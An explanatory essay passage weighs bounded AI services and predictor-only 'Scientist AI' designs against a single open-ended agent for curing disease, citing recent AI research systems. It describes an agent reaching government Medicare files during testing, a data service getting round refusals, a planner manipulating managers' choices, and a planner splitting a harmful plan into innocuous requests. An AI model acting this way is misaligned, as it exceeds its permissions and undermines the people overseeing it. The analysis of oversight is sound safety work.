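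Withholding a release protects the people a product would have affected, but the Medicare agent reached a real government's files while OpenAI was still testing it. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, one of the six obligations that Australia is considering for AI companies is to maintain safety controls at every stage of a model's development as well as after deployment. For an agent meant to work on a disease, those controls would apply during the months when its developers are still testing whether it accepts a refusal.

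## Can a cure be pursued without one open-ended agent?

The argument for instrumental convergence starts with someone giving an AI system a whole mission, such as curing a disease. Some critics think this is unnecessary because researchers could split the work into small jobs, give each to a separate system, and let people decide what to do next. The Medicare breach shows that a system with a small job can still behave badly, but it would at least have no reason to acquire a second laboratory.

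### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest version of this proposal, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that does a particular kind of task for someone, such as translating text. Even if a translation program knew more chemistry and history than any person, its task would still be to turn one text into another. Some services would build new services, so the whole collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler argues that tasks with limited time and resources don't naturally give rise to convergent instrumental goals.

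Drexler replies to Soares's example of a superintelligent system that cures cancer by kidnapping test subjects. Biomedical research consists of very different activities, and Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers teaching all of them to one generic system as a single task. Funding decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical care already need human oversight, usually by law, so he considers oversight "part of the task". AI tools could improve oversight by describing what a research plan would mean for the people affected, or by predicting which parts they would object to. He thinks developers could do this without a formal definition of human welfare, just as they built translation programs without a formal definition of a good translation.

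Dividing the work among services works well against kidnapping, because a service that designs molecules has no use for captives. It also removes each service's incentive to keep testing. In the candidate model, a service that has to propose twenty drug candidates gains nothing from a twenty-first. But someone has to decide whether to order more, and that person still has a reason to, because the extra candidate adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a cure.

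*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas well worth engaging with but doubted many of his conclusions. Four years after his report, Drexler thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had always allowed for agents that each do one stable task. But his claim that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value looks weaker now that the leading AI companies are trying hard to build them.

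### A system that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose another way to avoid giving an AI the mission. They say that agency requires intelligence, goals, and *affordances*, meaning ways of acting on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals or affordances. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Each question would go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions.

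In research, the system would consider several competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to its data. In the earlier example, ten candidates all depend on one theory with a 50% chance of being right. If all ten fail, that chance falls to 26%. On average, the ten tests provide 0.44 bits of information about the theory, where one bit would settle the question. A single experiment that tests the theory directly and is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. A system choosing by information alone would suggest the direct experiment, even though it can't cure anybody, and the team would decide whether to run it.

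Knowledge can be an open-ended goal too, because more data nearly always reduces uncertainty a little. A system that acted to learn as much as possible about a disease would have much the same reasons to acquire laboratories and patient records as one pursuing a cure. The design is safer only because its system proposes experiments and doesn't carry them out. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded for accurate predictions over the long term might try to make the world more predictable, so they would train theirs on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the effects of its answers.

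Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor would learn to treat most texts as evidence that somebody made a claim, and to explain that evidence, so that it doesn't adopt the writer's goals. A guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to lead to harm. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger and nothing in the training rewards those. The proof offers little protection against smaller failures, which need no coordination. For example, one mistaken answer could lead a hospital to release records it should have withheld. The argument also doesn't cover honest errors or deliberate misuse.

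The proposal is still some way from a working system. The 2026 paper sets out requirements but not a finished algorithm for preparing the data, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI in November 2026 as still under construction. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to the same article. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's core components. Canada has since promised the project 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, partly to speed up scientific research, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Nobody yet knows whether a predictor trained this way would be as good at biology as a system trained by reward.

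### A disease programme in pieces

A drug programme divides fairly naturally into five stages. The table shows one way to share the work between AI systems and people.

| Stage | What the AI system does | Does it answer or act? | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Ranks the genes and proteins that may drive the disease | Answers | The lead scientist picks one |
| Designing molecules | Proposes compounds and predicts their effects | Answers | Chemists choose which to make |
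| Running assays (laboratory tests) | Controls robots and measures results | Acts | The head of the laboratory approves each batch |
| Planning trials | Drafts the protocol and estimates recruitment | Answers, unless it contacts hospitals or patients | The company and an ethics committee |
| Applying for approval | Assembles the evidence and drafts the application | Answers, unless it writes to the regulator | The company signs and the regulator rules |

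A system that fetches its own data is acting on other people's computers, even if its only task is to rank targets. The Medicare agent did so when it was only trying to look something up. To limit the first stage to answering, a team would have to give the system a fixed collection of data and no way to get more.

Bounded tasks can also go wrong in ways unrelated to gathering resources. If the team scores a recruitment service on enrolling 300 patients by June, playing down the drug's risks will raise its score. Capping the target at 300 removes the incentive to recruit more patients, but it doesn't protect those 300 from being misled. The programme still needs an ethics committee even if every system in it has a narrow task.

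### How much people directed the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Google's AI co-scientist comes closest to a system that only answers questions. Its agents, built on the company's Gemini model, propose and criticise hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), scientists supply the research objective and the system suggests ideas for them to test. It helped identify existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and laboratory tests on cells supported some of them. This result is early, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

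Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, had more influence over the next research steps. Some of its agents read the literature and another analysed experimental data. Robin suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for another purpose. A follow-up experiment pointed to a particular gene (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) say the system automates the key intellectual steps of science, but they call the approach "semi-autonomous". People did the laboratory work and finished the manuscript (*FlowSearch*, 2025), so they could have refused any experiment that Robin proposed.

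AI has also contributed to drugs that are further along in development. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes a project in which AI chose the protein TNIK as a target, and a programme based on that target reached Phase 2, the middle stage of human trials.

The most disputed case is more recent. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes. The list then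 shrank to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said the same analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

People chose the database and the family of enzymes, while the agents judged what was interesting. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and no journal has reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

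Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told CNN that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding". The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

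The overlap alone doesn't show that Claude drew on Mestre's drafts. Anthropic says its agents found the data, from a 2022 experiment, on their own. Mestre says his group analysed the same data, so both could have reached the same result independently. If he is right that Claude used his drafts, a company would have obtained four years of unpublished biology through its customers, without any agent setting out to get it. Mestre is now winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

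People set the question in all of these projects, and they also did the bench work in the three most recent. That fits Drexler's picture, but people may have done these jobs only because the machines couldn't yet do them. *The Insider* reports that Anthropic's laboratory is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with minimal human involvement.

### Who joins the pieces?

Someone has to read each result and decide what to order next. If an AI planner takes that job with the instruction "find a cure", it has the open-ended goal, and the services carry out its plans. Each of its requests could look harmless because no service would see the whole plan. For example, it might ask one service which hospitals hold records of Parkinson's patients, another which of those hospitals answer outside requests without a committee's review, and a third to draft a letter.

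Drexler proposes that the planner offer several options, with projected costs, benefits and risks, and let people choose. He recognises that a planner rewarded for results would benefit from manipulating the choice. For example, if a manager is deciding between a 64% chance of a cure with twenty candidates and a 92% chance with fifty, a planner rewarded for a cure can raise the chance of one by 28 percentage points by persuading the manager to choose the larger programme. His remedy is to have the planner work out the best result for each possible decision without trying to influence which one the manager makes.

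Rewarding the planner for accurate forecasts instead would not be enough. Under a common rule, the penalty for a probability forecast is the square of its error. An honest planner would then expect a penalty of 0.23 on the 64% programme but only 0.07 on the 92% one, because the likelier outcome is easier to predict, so it would still do better if the manager chose the bigger budget. Training on a fixed record of past programmes, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, removes this problem because the manager's choice never affects the planner's score.

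Bengio and colleagues also warn that asking their system for plans could bring back the dangers of agency. Anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to reach some goal and feeding back what happened. A drug programme does almost the same thing when the team gets a result, asks what to try next, and tries it. A team that always took the advice would have built an agent that acts through people. Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". The person would formally remain in charge, but the protection this offers depends on how often they would say no.

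Newer descriptions of Scientist AI include a component that acts. In *AI Safety* (2026), a separate program proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor supervises it by estimating their consequences. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise assigns searching and tool use to separate code that people can audit. The predictor would be a useful check on a planner, especially if it evaluated the whole sequence of requests instead of each one alone. The planner could still have an open-ended goal, so the programme's safety would depend on this check.

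### Speed and persistence

Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours AI systems that do more on their own, and that global coordination is the only solution. Drexler expects people to hand over quick tactical decisions to AI but keep the strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed.

Both could be right about different parts of a drug programme. Suppose a person takes a week to approve each step. The wait adds 2% to a round of laboratory tests that takes a year, but it makes a database search that takes 21 hours, as Anthropic's did, nine times as long. Teams would therefore be quickest to drop human approval for searches and molecule design, and slowest for trials. Unfortunately, the fast stages are also where a system would look for data and computing power. Users may want even less human approval, since a patient with six months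 to live has little reason to want a planner that waits for committees.

Drexler expects efficiency to keep services focused on their jobs, since developers who optimise a system hard will remove whatever doesn't help. That is a good reason to doubt that a translation program would secretly plan a takeover, but the same pressure could favour a data service that gets past refusals, as in the earlier example of the locked database.

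Customers could unintentionally reward AI systems that work around refusals. Suppose two firms offer a service that gathers data for a two-year programme, and 5% of the 200 requests involved are refused. One firm's system stops and asks each time, which takes three days per refusal, while the other's finds a way round. The second system finishes a month sooner. A customer who sees only the delivery date will choose that service, and the first firm will have a commercial reason to make its system more persistent, even if neither system has an open-ended goal.

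### The organisation in charge

An organisation that divides the search for a cure among AI services still has an open-ended goal. It gains as much from a larger budget as a single agent would, and charities and companies with medical missions gathered money and laboratories long before they had AI. Dividing the work leaves the incentive to gather resources with people rather than with the AI services. The law can punish people, and they usually care about more than one thing.

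Drexler thinks unsafe development is mainly a problem of bad actors, provided that safety doesn't slow development much. Bengio and colleagues look to security measures, law and regulation to stop people turning a predictor into an agent. It is reasonable to put the responsibility on people, but AI services would also make an organisation easier to misuse. At present, a dishonest research programme needs many people to go along with it. Suppose a plan to use patient records without consent needs twelve employees, each with a 20% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody objects is 7%. If AI services do ten of those jobs and each service sees only its own harmless task, the chance rises to 64%.

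Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ. But the organisation could restore some of the protection by keeping a few people at the points where the programme spends money, opens records or approaches patients, and giving them a view of the whole plan and the authority to stop it. With five such people, the chance that nobody objects falls to 33%.
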